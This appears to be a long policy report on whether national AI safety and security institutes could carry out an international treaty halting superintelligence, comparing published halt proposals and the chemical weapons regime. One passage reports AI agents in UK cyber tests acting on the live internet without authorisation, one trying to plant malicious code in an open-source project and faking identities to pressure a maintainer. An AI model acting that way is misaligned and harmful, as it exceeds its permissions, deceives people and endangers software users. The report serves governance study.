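# Could national AI safety and security institutes carry out an international halt on superintelligence?

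## The institutes, their network and the idea of a halt treaty

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test and study the most advanced AI models. The United Kingdom set up the first in 2023. About ten governments now run one, though some have dropped the word "safety" from the name. Most of them have belonged to an international network since November 2024. Several authors have proposed a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work.

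A treaty of that kind would need someone in each country to find out who is training which AI systems and to stop any training that exceeds the treaty's limits. The institutes are the obvious candidates because governments' experts in testing these systems work there. But governments didn't found them for this job, and it isn't clear which parts of it they could do.

### The basic terms

A halt treaty is an agreement between states to stop AI development beyond a set limit, so that nobody builds superintelligence until the parties judge it safe. Most proposals put the limit on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The limit could also be based on capability evaluations, which test what a trained model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network unaided.

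Treaties bind states, but most of the developers are companies. Each state therefore has to turn its treaty obligations into domestic rules and assign an office, called the national implementing authority, to apply them. This authority collects reports, issues licences, carries out inspections, passes information to the treaty organisation and receives foreign inspectors. The treaty organisation has its own permanent staff, the international secretariat, who answer to it rather than to any one state.

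Suppose the households of a village share one well in a drought and agree to limit how much each draws per day. This agreement corresponds to the treaty. Each household appoints one of its members to keep the family within its ration, write down the daily figure and open the gate when somebody comes to check. That member corresponds to the national implementing authority, and the written figure to a declaration, a state's formal report of the facilities and activities that a treaty covers. The households also jointly pay a caretaker, who works for the whole village and corresponds to the secretariat. The caretaker reads the meters, which is the job of an inspectorate, the part of a secretariat that checks whether states comply. If a meter looks wrong, the caretaker may take it to a villager with a good workbench, after checking that this villager measures accurately. The workbench corresponds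 to a designated laboratory, a national laboratory that the treaty organisation has tested and approved to analyse evidence for it.

The comparison fails on measurement. Litres are easy to count, and training compute is at least a number, but nobody has a settled way to measure how capable an AI model is or how close it is to a limit that a treaty might set. The institutes have been working on this problem.

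### From Bletchley to San Francisco

Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, traces the institutes to the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-nine states, including China, endorsed the summit's declaration, a political commitment to identify AI risks of shared concern and study them together. The UK then founded its AI Safety Institute, the first state-backed body devoted solely to evaluating the safety of advanced models. Over the next two years the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India set up their own.

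Governments set up AI safety institutes because companies were testing their own models and governments wanted an independent assessment. The institutes need access to privately owned models, often before release. The UK institute got that access through partnerships with the leading laboratories, and the American and Singaporean institutes followed. These arrangements are voluntary, and Wählisch (2026) points out in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that an institute that criticises a company too forcefully may lose the access it needs for its next test.

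The institutes had begun to organise among themselves by May 2024, when governments at a second summit, in Seoul, issued a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science. Ten members founded the Network at a meeting in San Francisco on 21 November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China and India were not founding members, although China had endorsed the Bletchley declaration a year before and India had an institute or was about to get one. Australia, Kenya and the Commission were founding members but are not on Rachovitsa's list of institutes, which is presumably why the founders referred to "government mandated offices" as well as institutes.

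In its mission statement the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) was modest about what it was. "Our institutes and offices are technical organisations", the members wrote, whose aims are to advance AI safety, help governments and society understand the risks, and suggest solutions. They set themselves four areas of work:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced systems;
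- common practices for testing, which might include joint tests;
- shared approaches to matters such as how to interpret a test result;
- inclusion, meaning help for countries with less capacity of their own.

Each of these is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so a member shares the results of its domestic evaluations only if it sees fit. The statement contains no duty to report, no right to inspect another member's laboratories or companies, and no procedure for responding to an alarming test result. An inspectorate under a halt treaty would need roughly the opposite terms, because it most needs to see the evidence that a state would rather keep private.

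The founders set up the Network for scientific cooperation and described it accurately. Anyone who wants to use it to carry out a treaty would start with shared methods and working relationships, but would have to get all the necessary powers from elsewhere.

### Four changes of name

The names have changed often enough to confuse anyone who looks away for a year.

| Date | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|
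| February 2025 | UK AI Safety Institute | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) |
| June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| December 2025 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| Autumn 2026 | CAISI | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

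Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced the first change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute had been renamed to better reflect its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The renaming came with some practical changes. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced a new criminal misuse team inside the institute, to work with the Home Office. It also announced an agreement with the AI company Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow.

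Rachovitsa sees the change as a real narrowing. On her definitions, AI security means protecting AI systems from outside threats and malicious people, while AI safety covers all risks to individuals and society, intended or not. The distinction matters a good deal for a halt because people who want to stop superintelligence mostly fear a system that escapes human control without anyone intending it, which she would class as a safety risk. An institute that studied only malicious users would no longer study the main risk the treaty is meant to prevent.

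In practice, safety and security have been harder to separate. Wählisch reports that in July 2026, AI agents undergoing cyber tests at the UK institute took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project and invented fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The institute had given the agent internet access and was not monitoring it. The test was security work, but it exposed a clear safety problem. The UK institute discovered the behaviour and published an account of it, which is evidence against the idea that it has stopped caring about unintended risks.

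The American change went further. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI was to develop guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry write voluntary standards. Wählisch sees the revised mission as putting more weight on national security, innovation and American competitiveness. Rachovitsa adds that NIST told the centre's partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them.

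NIST also said the US takes part in the Network to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". This is an ordinary aim for a government but an awkward starting point for a halt, because a halt without China would not last long, and China would have to trust some of the same people to handle evidence about China.

The second American change was a new name for the testing centre. At the end of September 2026 President Trump ordered every executive department and agency to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in its correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The White House said the new term better captures the promise and fast-growing capabilities of the technology, according to Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. NIST's topic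 page *Super intelligence* (2017) had its new title by 30 September. By 12 October the testing centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Giella's account of the order does not mention the centre, but the timing makes it very likely that the order led to the new name.

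This time the unit's name seems to have changed but not its job. Reuters still described it as a Commerce Department unit that evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities and has a part in the administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment. But who directed the unit was changing, and according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), its officials were reporting informally to the White House by November.

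The "Super Intelligence" in CAISSI's name covers far more than the superintelligence that a halt treaty would forbid. The order defines its term by pointing to the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans. That definition is broad enough to include spam filters. A treaty that banned "super intelligence" and left the definition to the US executive branch would therefore ban them too, and its drafters would have to deal with this problem early. Usage also varies within the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom of California has ordered the state's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Giella found both terms in use at several federal departments.

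The Network changed its name between the two American episodes. Its members met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change on 9 December. According to the announcement, the new name reflected the group's evolving priorities and would help the science of measurement keep pace with the technology. The UK became Network Coordinator.

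Rachovitsa writes that the US and the UK had earlier tried and failed to rename the Network, and that the US took no part in the second and third joint testing exercises. The director of South Korea's institute responded to the American and British shift by saying that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". By December the Network had been renamed, and its new name contains neither "safety" nor "institutes". The tone also changed. In 2024 the members wrote about both minimising harm and the benefits of AI. The British announcement of 2025 emphasises public trust, on the grounds that it speeds adoption.

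Politically, all four changes are a retreat from anything like a halt. A minister who has just renamed an institute to stress growth or innovation is unlikely to offer it as the office that shuts down training runs. The outlook for the technical work is better, because a treaty organisation would need measurements that others can reproduce far more than an institute's general opinions on safety.

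### What the Network has done in 2026

The Network has made slow progress on that narrower ground. In February 2026 it published what its members agreed on about evaluating AI systems and what they did not. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement. Most of them seem to be general good research practice, such as deciding what an evaluation is for before running it, reporting methods so that others can repeat the work, including estimates of uncertainty, checking the transcripts for faults, and testing in more than one language.

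The questions that members left open matter more for a halt treaty, because its drafters would face them too. Members had not settled whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how a capability leads to real harm, which measurements should come first when money and people are short, or how much to publish when a detailed method might help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. They also had no settled way to test a whole AI system, including the model's tools and surroundings, and not just the model. An inspectorate under a halt treaty would have to decide what to test for and how much of its method to show the state under inspection.

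The members planned to meet next at the AI summit in India that month, and in July they gathered in Seoul alongside another research conference. By then they had completed their first joint guidance document, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes as a text for third-party evaluators, meaning testers outside the companies that build the models. The guidance covers how to define an evaluation's purpose and choose suitable benchmarks, how to keep model settings and scoring criteria comparable between evaluations, what logs to keep and how to find bugs.

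It also covers capability elicitation, the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. Two laboratories that test the same model with unequal effort will report different capabilities, and the one that makes less effort will judge the model safer. If a treaty limit depended on capability, a state could stay under the limit by having its models tested badly.

Three members had meanwhile published answers to the questions from February. Singapore's institute addressed how to test whole systems. Canada's argued for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, except where material is sensitive, such as test sets on biological weapons. The French body recommended that evaluators with few resources first ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. The next round of joint guidance is meant to focus on AI agents.

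The US has played a larger part in this than Rachovitsa's account of its withdrawal suggests. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, NIST could fairly say that the February consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work, and the July document builds on a NIST guideline. The US skipped joint tests but kept shaping the common method. A country that distrusts international oversight might reasonably act this way, influencing how everyone measures while sharing fewer of its own measurements.

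In July 2026, AISI still listed the same ten network members as in San Francisco. China and India were not among them. Germany is the most likely new member. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an institute, and *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) interprets German joint statements with France and the UK as a sign that the government intends the institute to join. The institute began as a "virtual" body that draws on staff of the federal cybersecurity office and the federal network regulator.

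When the German government was designing its institute in mid-2026, it had three years of other countries' experience to draw on, and it chose a purely non-regulatory mandate. Enforcement stays with the European Commission's AI Office and the national market surveillance authorities. Pralle and colleagues report interest groups' argument that developers will cooperate more readily with a body that cannot punish them. If that is right, the lack of enforcement power that helps an institute get access to models also makes it a poor choice for ordering a company to stop.

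### Where a halt would put the institutes

As far as is publicly known, no government has yet asked an institute to prepare for a halt. The closest thing to an official move towards international control is a call by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission, which the Dutch government published on 22 September 2026. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, the signatories want mandatory testing of frontier models before release. They also ask UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds. These measures would regulate AI development and let it continue, but a body that verifies compliance and monitors thresholds would need much of the same machinery as a halt.

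The Network's members were divided over signing. Canada, Australia, Singapore and the Commission signed, but the US, the UK, France and Japan did not. China and India did not sign either. In the same week, however, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming presidency of the G20. In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders called in early December for Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. That would be a national law, so an international halt would still require a treaty.

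Under a halt treaty, an institute could be in any of four positions. It could become its country's national implementing authority, with the power to license and inspect, and to order a company to stop. It could remain a laboratory, designated to test models and analyse evidence for an international inspectorate while a ministry dealt with the companies. It could form the basis of the treaty's secretariat, if governments moved its staff and methods into an international organisation. Or governments could bypass it and give the work to intelligence services, existing regulators or a new body. Countries could choose differently, and one institute might hold two positions at once.

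## What the published halt proposals would have national bodies do

Only two of the main published proposals for a halt name the institutes and give them a job. One would have them judge when AI has become too dangerous to develop further, and the other would turn them into regulators that license companies and order shutdowns. The most detailed proposal, a draft agreement of fifteen articles, assigns much work to national governments but none to an institute. One campaign group's plan includes no national bodies.

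The proposals give national bodies different jobs mostly because they limit different things. A treaty that limits what models can do requires someone to test the models, which the institutes' staff know how to do. A limit on training compute mainly requires people who can find computer chips and check how their owners use them, which is closer to customs or police work.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

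The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, proposed this treaty in *Time* magazine in 2024. A year later, in *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, it described the treaty as a plan to pause AI when the institutes judge that the risks have become unacceptable. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) worked out the details in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, after reviewing other proposals published since 2023.

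Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, states agree on a level of training compute above which development needs close oversight. The proposal gives no figure and leaves the institutes to set the level, revise it and decide how to count compute. The last decision matters because experts disagree about whether to include the computing done after the main training. A company that wants to train a model above the level faces three audits. The institutes or other public bodies test the model at intervals during its development, and can examine its inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private firms can do the other two audits, which cover the developer's information security and its governance, meaning its procedures for managing risk and how seriously its staff take safety.

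Under the proposals, bodies other than the institutes would do some of the national work. Cloud companies would report their customers' use of compute to a "designated authority", which need not be the institute, and states would track chip shipments through customs and financial records. An international institution might carry out the inspections, because states would then have less reason to suspect each other.

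Scholefield and colleagues are less clear about who would pause development. Their abstract gives a network of institutes "authority to pause development if risks are unacceptable". In their recommendations, the institutes only determine that the risk is unacceptable, and states must then make sure that development stops. The second version is easier to imagine, because a British institute could hardly give orders to a company in California, but it lets a government delay after its own institute has found the risk unacceptable. The proposal also has no voting rule, so if the British institute found a model unacceptable and the American one did not, it would be unclear whether the American government had to act.

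The *Time* article chose the institutes because they specialise in testing models and, as public bodies, are independent of the mostly private developers. Scholefield and colleagues add some evidence that the arrangement can work. In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which showed that public bodies can audit leading models and share information across a border. They also cite Merlin Stein and others, who argue that public auditors with security clearances should carry out tests of critical risks, which may require access to a model's internals.

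This evidence comes from two friendly governments testing models with the developers' consent. A treaty would have to cover less friendly cases. Marta Ziosi and others, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, expect that an institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country. Other countries would then have to accept its results without repeating the tests. That would be hardest between the United States and China, and the treaty would not be effective without both. When the paper came out, China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

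### Who decides when AI is too dangerous

The *Time* article's headline promised a solution to AI's existential risk. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum called this clickbait because the article left the crucial details for the institutes to work out later. Barten replied that the magazine had chosen the headline, and he changed it on the forum. He maintained that a solution exists and that the article was meant to outline it, but he conceded that others would have to fill in a lot, including when to pause. The article had argued that this question was hard, that someone would have to answer it, and that the institutes were best placed to do so.

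Governments can all agree to stop before AI escapes human control without agreeing on when to stop, if each expects the institutes to give a different answer. The institutes don't claim to have the answer. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's 2024 statement that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe.

In Barten's defence, legislators often delegate technical limits. The EU's AI Act lets the European AI Office revise its compute threshold, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI gave the commerce secretary a similar power. But in both cases politicians had already chosen a starting number (10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in the US), whereas the institutes would start from the phrase "unacceptable risk".

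The institutes would also need to know what to do with inconclusive evidence, and the proposal gives conflicting guidance. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Their next sentence requires states to pause development if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. In many real cases, an institute would have some worrying results but couldn't prove the risk either acceptable or unacceptable.

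Their review includes advocates of each rule. Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous. A model that answers questions about biology may not be able to help a novice make a weapon, so he wants tests whose results nobody could explain away, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could build a bioweapon with a model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would make developers provide positive evidence of safety, as companies in other high-risk industries do. They accept that developers can't yet explain how a system reaches its conclusions, so they suggest broader risk assessments for now.

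Miotti and Wasil's rule suits a halt much better because it stops a training run when its safety is uncertain, so an institute can do its job even with imperfect tests. Righetti's rule would let every gap in the tests count in the developer's favour.

### An agreement led by Washington and Beijing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, has published a draft in which the limits are already numbers. The drafters, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have preferred to limit capabilities. They chose training compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and a test afterwards may come too late. Articles II and IV contain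 these limits:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a model.
- Above 10²³ operations, nobody may give an existing model further training.
- Above 10²² operations, any permitted training needs approval beforehand and monitoring throughout.
- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without asking.

The upper limit is low enough to ban training on a scale that several companies had already passed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Those companies could keep running their existing models.

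Article III puts an Executive Council in charge. Its initial members are the United States and China, and it decides by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body, an international secretariat below the Council, has several divisions, including ones for tracking chips, controlling research and testing models. Its director-general can change the compute limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and either Council member can veto any Technical Body decision.

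For training runs between the lower and upper limits, Article IV requires the state to submit a report before the run starts, including all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must then approve the run in writing. This applies in every member country, so a British company planning such a run would need approval from both inspectors, while the British institute would have no formal say.

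The Technical Body can order a pause during a training run if its monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". Under Article XIII, its officials also test the finished models, at its own facilities or in monitored data centres. This testing is the part of the agreement closest to what the institutes do now, but Scher and colleagues assign it to an international body.

They don't fully escape the problem of the danger line. "Worrisome" is no more precise than "unacceptable", and the conditions for ending the halt are also open to debate. But a wrong judgment should do less damage when no permitted model is very large. The veto is a more serious weakness. On a plain reading of Article III, the United States and China could each cancel a pause order against one of their own companies.

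### The national work in the MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues do not name an institute anywhere, so the national duties have to come from the articles themselves. The main ones are these:

- **Training (Article IV).** The state bans runs above the limits, reports permitted runs above 10²² in advance, and halts any illegal run that it discovers.
- **Chips (Article V).** Within 120 days the state finds every large cluster of AI chips, moves it to a declared facility and registers its location, type, quantity and serial numbers. It updates the register at least every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any chips.
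- **Monitoring (Article VII).** The state accepts continuous checks at these facilities. If the Technical Body can't verify how someone is using the chips, the chips go off.
- **Information (Article X).** The state runs a confidential channel for whistleblowers and opens a suspected site within 24 hours when the Council calls a challenge inspection, meaning a short-notice search.
- **Disputes (Article XI).** When another party raises a concern, the state acknowledges it within 36 hours and explains itself within five days.

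A cluster counts as large if its capacity exceeds that of 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues derive this threshold from the compute limits. On fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, they would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A group with fewer chips could therefore hardly break the ban in a practical time.

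A training run on 100,000 H100 chips would pass 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. No national authority could serve notice on a company and hear its objections in that time. The authority would have to approve the run beforehand and monitor the chips constantly, so it would need staff or instruments on site.

Finding the chips would be a large job. The drafters think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100s, because large buildings with heavy power use are hard to hide. Domestic authorities would look for smaller clusters using compulsory reporting, sales records, interviews with technicians, physical inspections and sting operations against smugglers. An appendix sets out a timetable: clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10, above 100 by day 100, and the rest over two years. Article V allows only 120 days for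 everything, so a national authority that followed the appendix would miss the treaty's deadline by more than a year.

Other parties would check on the authority throughout. A government might hide a project from its own inspectors or order them to overlook it, so the Technical Body's inspectors would accompany domestic officials when they move chips. The United States and China would also run their own verification through their intelligence services, and the Technical Body would have to pass both countries everything it receives.

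Only Article IX would require a state to create or empower a particular agency, and that agency would deal with research. Scher and colleagues would restrict research because better algorithms would undermine any fixed compute limit. On their figures, the compute needed for a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and someone could then train it in a week on unregistered chips.

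The agency would keep in touch with people who work close to the forbidden areas, explain the rules to them and punish violations. It would also run a secure channel for researchers who make a forbidden discovery by accident. The number of people involved is manageable. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work.

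An institute would have one advantage in this job, since its staff already know many of these researchers. But it could lose their cooperation if it had the power to impose penalties. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the US Department of Energy and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which guard nuclear secrets. Their list of steps that governments could take immediately includes a US government team to assess AI models, but they don't mention CAISI, which was already doing much of that work. They may not have thought of the institutes as part of a halt.

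MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter restatement from May 2026, describes the Article IX agency more broadly, as one that would "enforce and document compliance within its jurisdiction". If that includes chips and training runs as well as research, the agency would be a full national implementing authority. The text of Article IX is narrower, so a state could comply with it while putting one office in charge of researchers and another in charge of chips.

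AI models now do a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, which weakens one of the agreement's assumptions. In August 2025 the drafters judged that running existing models, as opposed to training new ones, did not obviously help anyone much towards superintelligence, and this made monitoring easier. A national authority would now probably also have to know what the permitted models were working on, which the drafters themselves call much harder to verify.

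### The earlier draft

An earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that first made MIRI's case to a wide public. It sets the same compute and chip limits and gives the domestic agency the same duties, but its international arrangements are different. An International Superintelligence Agency answers to a conference in which every party has one vote, and to a council of 15 states made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states.

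This agency has its own inspectorate, whose staff review permitted training runs. Runs are approved by default if the staff do not respond within 30 days. The staff also carry out challenge inspections when a majority of the council agrees. The later version requires consensus between the two Council members, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory, which neither could do alone under the earlier draft. Scher and colleagues rely on the two countries' intelligence services to partly compensate for this.

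The later draft also changes who sees the information that countries declare. In the draft on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the agency keeps information about a declared training run to itself unless it finds a violation. In the later draft, the United States and China receive everything a British or Japanese authority declares. This gives the two powers the assurance they would probably demand, but it also gives every other government a reason to declare as little as possible.

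### Regulators first, treaty later

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge and colleagues, would first have countries pass laws and set up national institutions intended to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The next phase would add international institutions to stop rivalry between states or a rogue developer from undoing the national controls.

ControlAI, the campaign organisation that Miotti directs, has a specific body in mind for the national phase. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn the institutes into independent national regulators, with three kinds of licence:

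- a training licence for models that use more than 10²⁵ operations;
- a compute licence for cloud companies and data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, or roughly 100 H100s;
- an application licence for anyone who builds on a licensed model, automatic unless the application makes the model much more capable.

An AI Safety Board inside the regulator would set the thresholds and could order any model or application to be shut down. Some kinds of AI would be illegal at any scale, including superintelligence, AI that can escape its designated environment and AI that improves other AI. If a company broke these bans, the regulator could withdraw its licences, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges. In a version for the UK, ControlAI puts the regulator under the science and technology department and notes that the government has already promised to make the institute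 a statutory body.

The ban on AI that improves AI would be the hardest to apply. A reader of the plan called the ban too onerous. The authors answered that it covers only "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimisation instead of written by hand. The reader pointed out that nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, fits that description. A regulator enforcing the ban today would have to start with the leading laboratories, where AI models already write much of the code.

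Of all the proposals, this one requires the most from the institutes and the least diplomacy to begin, because a single country could pass the law without waiting for others. But the brief includes no international inspectorate, so foreign governments would have to take the regulator's word that it was refusing licences to its own country's companies.

### PauseAI, and the effect of the threshold

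The proposal from PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, assigns no tasks to national bodies. All UN member states would sign a treaty, and an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve large training runs and model releases. Nobody could train a general system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, without a guarantee of safety. A system counts as more powerful if it has more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), if it takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train, or if its developers can expect its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's. PauseAI also wants individual countries to pause right away, but does not say which national offices would carry out the pause. It suggests chip tracking, energy monitoring and searches of data centres, among other methods, but gives no national office the power to use them.

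Several other proposals in the review by Scholefield and colleagues fall between these models. Bilge's own draft treaty would allow training above 10²³ operations only in a joint international laboratory, and would ban it everywhere above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Robert Trager and others would have an international organisation certify whole countries. Firms would need a licence to train above 10²⁴ operations, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If a national regulator were lax, every AI company in the country could then lose its export markets, which is a stronger incentive than most treaties offer.

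The lowest threshold in the review is 10²¹ operations, in a treaty that Miotti and Wasil drafted in 2023. The highest threshold at which controls begin is 10²⁵, ten thousand times higher. On the assumptions behind the MIRI agreement, 16 H100s pass 10²¹ operations in less than a day but would need 20 years to reach 10²⁵. A national authority enforcing the low threshold would therefore have to supervise university laboratories and small start-ups, while one enforcing the high threshold could concentrate on a small number of companies. MIRI counts only about 30 models that had passed 10²⁵ by 2025, and an institute with a few hundred staff could plausibly keep track of their developers. But a high threshold leaves more room for dangerous models below it, and that room grows as algorithms improve.

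The table compares the five proposals that assign these powers most fully.

| Proposal | National body | International body | Who can order a stop | Role left for existing institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Institutes for model audits; a designated authority for cloud reports | Network of institutes; possibly an inspecting institution | States, after the institutes find the risk unacceptable | Set the compute threshold, test models, judge the risk |
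| MIRI agreement (Scher and colleagues) | An agency for research bans; unnamed domestic authorities for chips | Executive Council of the US and China; Coalition Technical Body | The Technical Body, subject to an American or Chinese veto; each state for illegal runs on its territory | None by name |
| Earlier draft treaty (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) | Same as in the MIRI agreement | International Superintelligence Agency, with a 15-state council | The agency; each state for illegal runs on its territory | None by name |
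| National regulators (ControlAI) | Institutes with new powers as independent regulators | None at first; *A Narrow Path* adds international institutions later | The regulator's AI Safety Board | Become the regulator |
| Global pause (PauseAI) | None | International AI safety agency | The agency, by refusing approval | None |

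## What a national implementing authority does, step by step

None of the halt proposals describes the daily work of a national implementing authority, but governments have run such offices for other treaties for decades. The closest model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, because it also controls something that private companies mostly do for harmless reasons. Nuclear safeguards, the checks that keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, require stricter measurement. In civil aviation, the international body mainly audits national regulators, which oversee the airlines themselves.

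### The chemical weapons model

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the convention from The Hague. Under OPCW's *Article VII*, each state has these duties at home:

- forbid everyone on its territory, companies included, to do what the convention forbids to states, and make violations a crime;
- apply that criminal law to its own citizens when they are abroad;
- name a National Authority as the contact point for the OPCW and for other states;
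- tell the OPCW which laws and administrative measures it has adopted;
- protect information that the OPCW gives it in confidence;
- help the OPCW's staff to do their work.

Treaties bind states rather than individuals, so the police need the criminal law to prosecute a chemist who makes nerve gas in a garage. Under an OPCW checklist for legislators, a state must also ban the transfer of certain chemicals to anyone in a country outside the convention, and forbid people to help or encourage others to break the rules. A halt treaty would need close equivalents, because AI researchers can take their knowledge to a country that hasn't joined, and a company can rent out computing power to customers it never meets.

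The OPCW lets each state decide how large its National Authority is and how much of the work it does itself. A country with little chemical industry may need only one or two people in a ministry, while a country with a large industry may set up a separate agency. Customs officers, police and prosecutors do much of the remaining work. The U.S. Code's *Designation of United States National Authority* gives the role to the State Department, which works with a group that includes the secretaries of commerce, defense and energy and the attorney general. The office that deals with the OPCW therefore doesn't need its own chemistry expertise. An American halt authority could follow the same pattern, with the State Department as contact point and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre as technical adviser.

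The British National Authority is a unit of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, whose *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) describes its routine. Each year the unit collects figures from about 350 companies, universities and other bodies, which must by law supply them and do so through a secure online database. The unit compiles the figures and sends them to the OPCW. It has to declare the past year's activities within 90 days of the year's end, and the next year's plans 60 or 90 days before that year begins, depending on the chemical. It also issues licences for the most dangerous chemicals. Eleven organisations received one in 2025, only two of them for production. The convention allows the whole country one tonne of these chemicals, so someone has to add up what all the licence holders have.

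British sites must by law admit the OPCW's inspectors, who came five times in 2025. Sixty-six organisations had declared that they produced ordinary organic chemicals, and three of the visits were to plants that make them. The inspectors give 120 hours' notice before visiting such a plant. The inspected state may send escorts, who arrange access, protect trade secrets and find people to answer questions. The escorts work for the government under inspection, which is one reason the inspectors bring their own equipment. At one plant in 2025, the inspectors took samples and analysed them to see whether the site's activities matched its declaration. After an inspection, the two sides go through the preliminary findings together.

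Many states declare late. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 101 states that had declared their 2024 activities by the end of March 2026, including some with nothing to report. Only 76 of them had met the deadline, which fell a year earlier. Belgium missed it by one day, Denmark by about two weeks and Kuwait by almost a year. Seventy-two states declared their 2025 activities on time. These delays rarely matter for a chemical plant, because it makes much the same products from year to year.

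National laws have spread more slowly than national offices. By 31 July 2025, according to OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 192 of the 193 parties had named a National Authority, but only 130 had laws covering everything that the OPCW treats as the minimum. That minimum has seven parts:

- definitions;
- controls on chemicals and their trade;
- a list of prohibited acts;
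- penalties;
- criminal law that reaches citizens abroad;
- a legal basis for detailed regulations;
- the National Authority itself.

Another 36 parties had laws covering some of these, and 27 had adopted none or had not told the OPCW of any. The convention was then 28 years old. Parties with declarable chemical plants need further rules, and progress on those has also been slow. OPCW (2019) counted 109 parties with such rules, and six years later there were 126.

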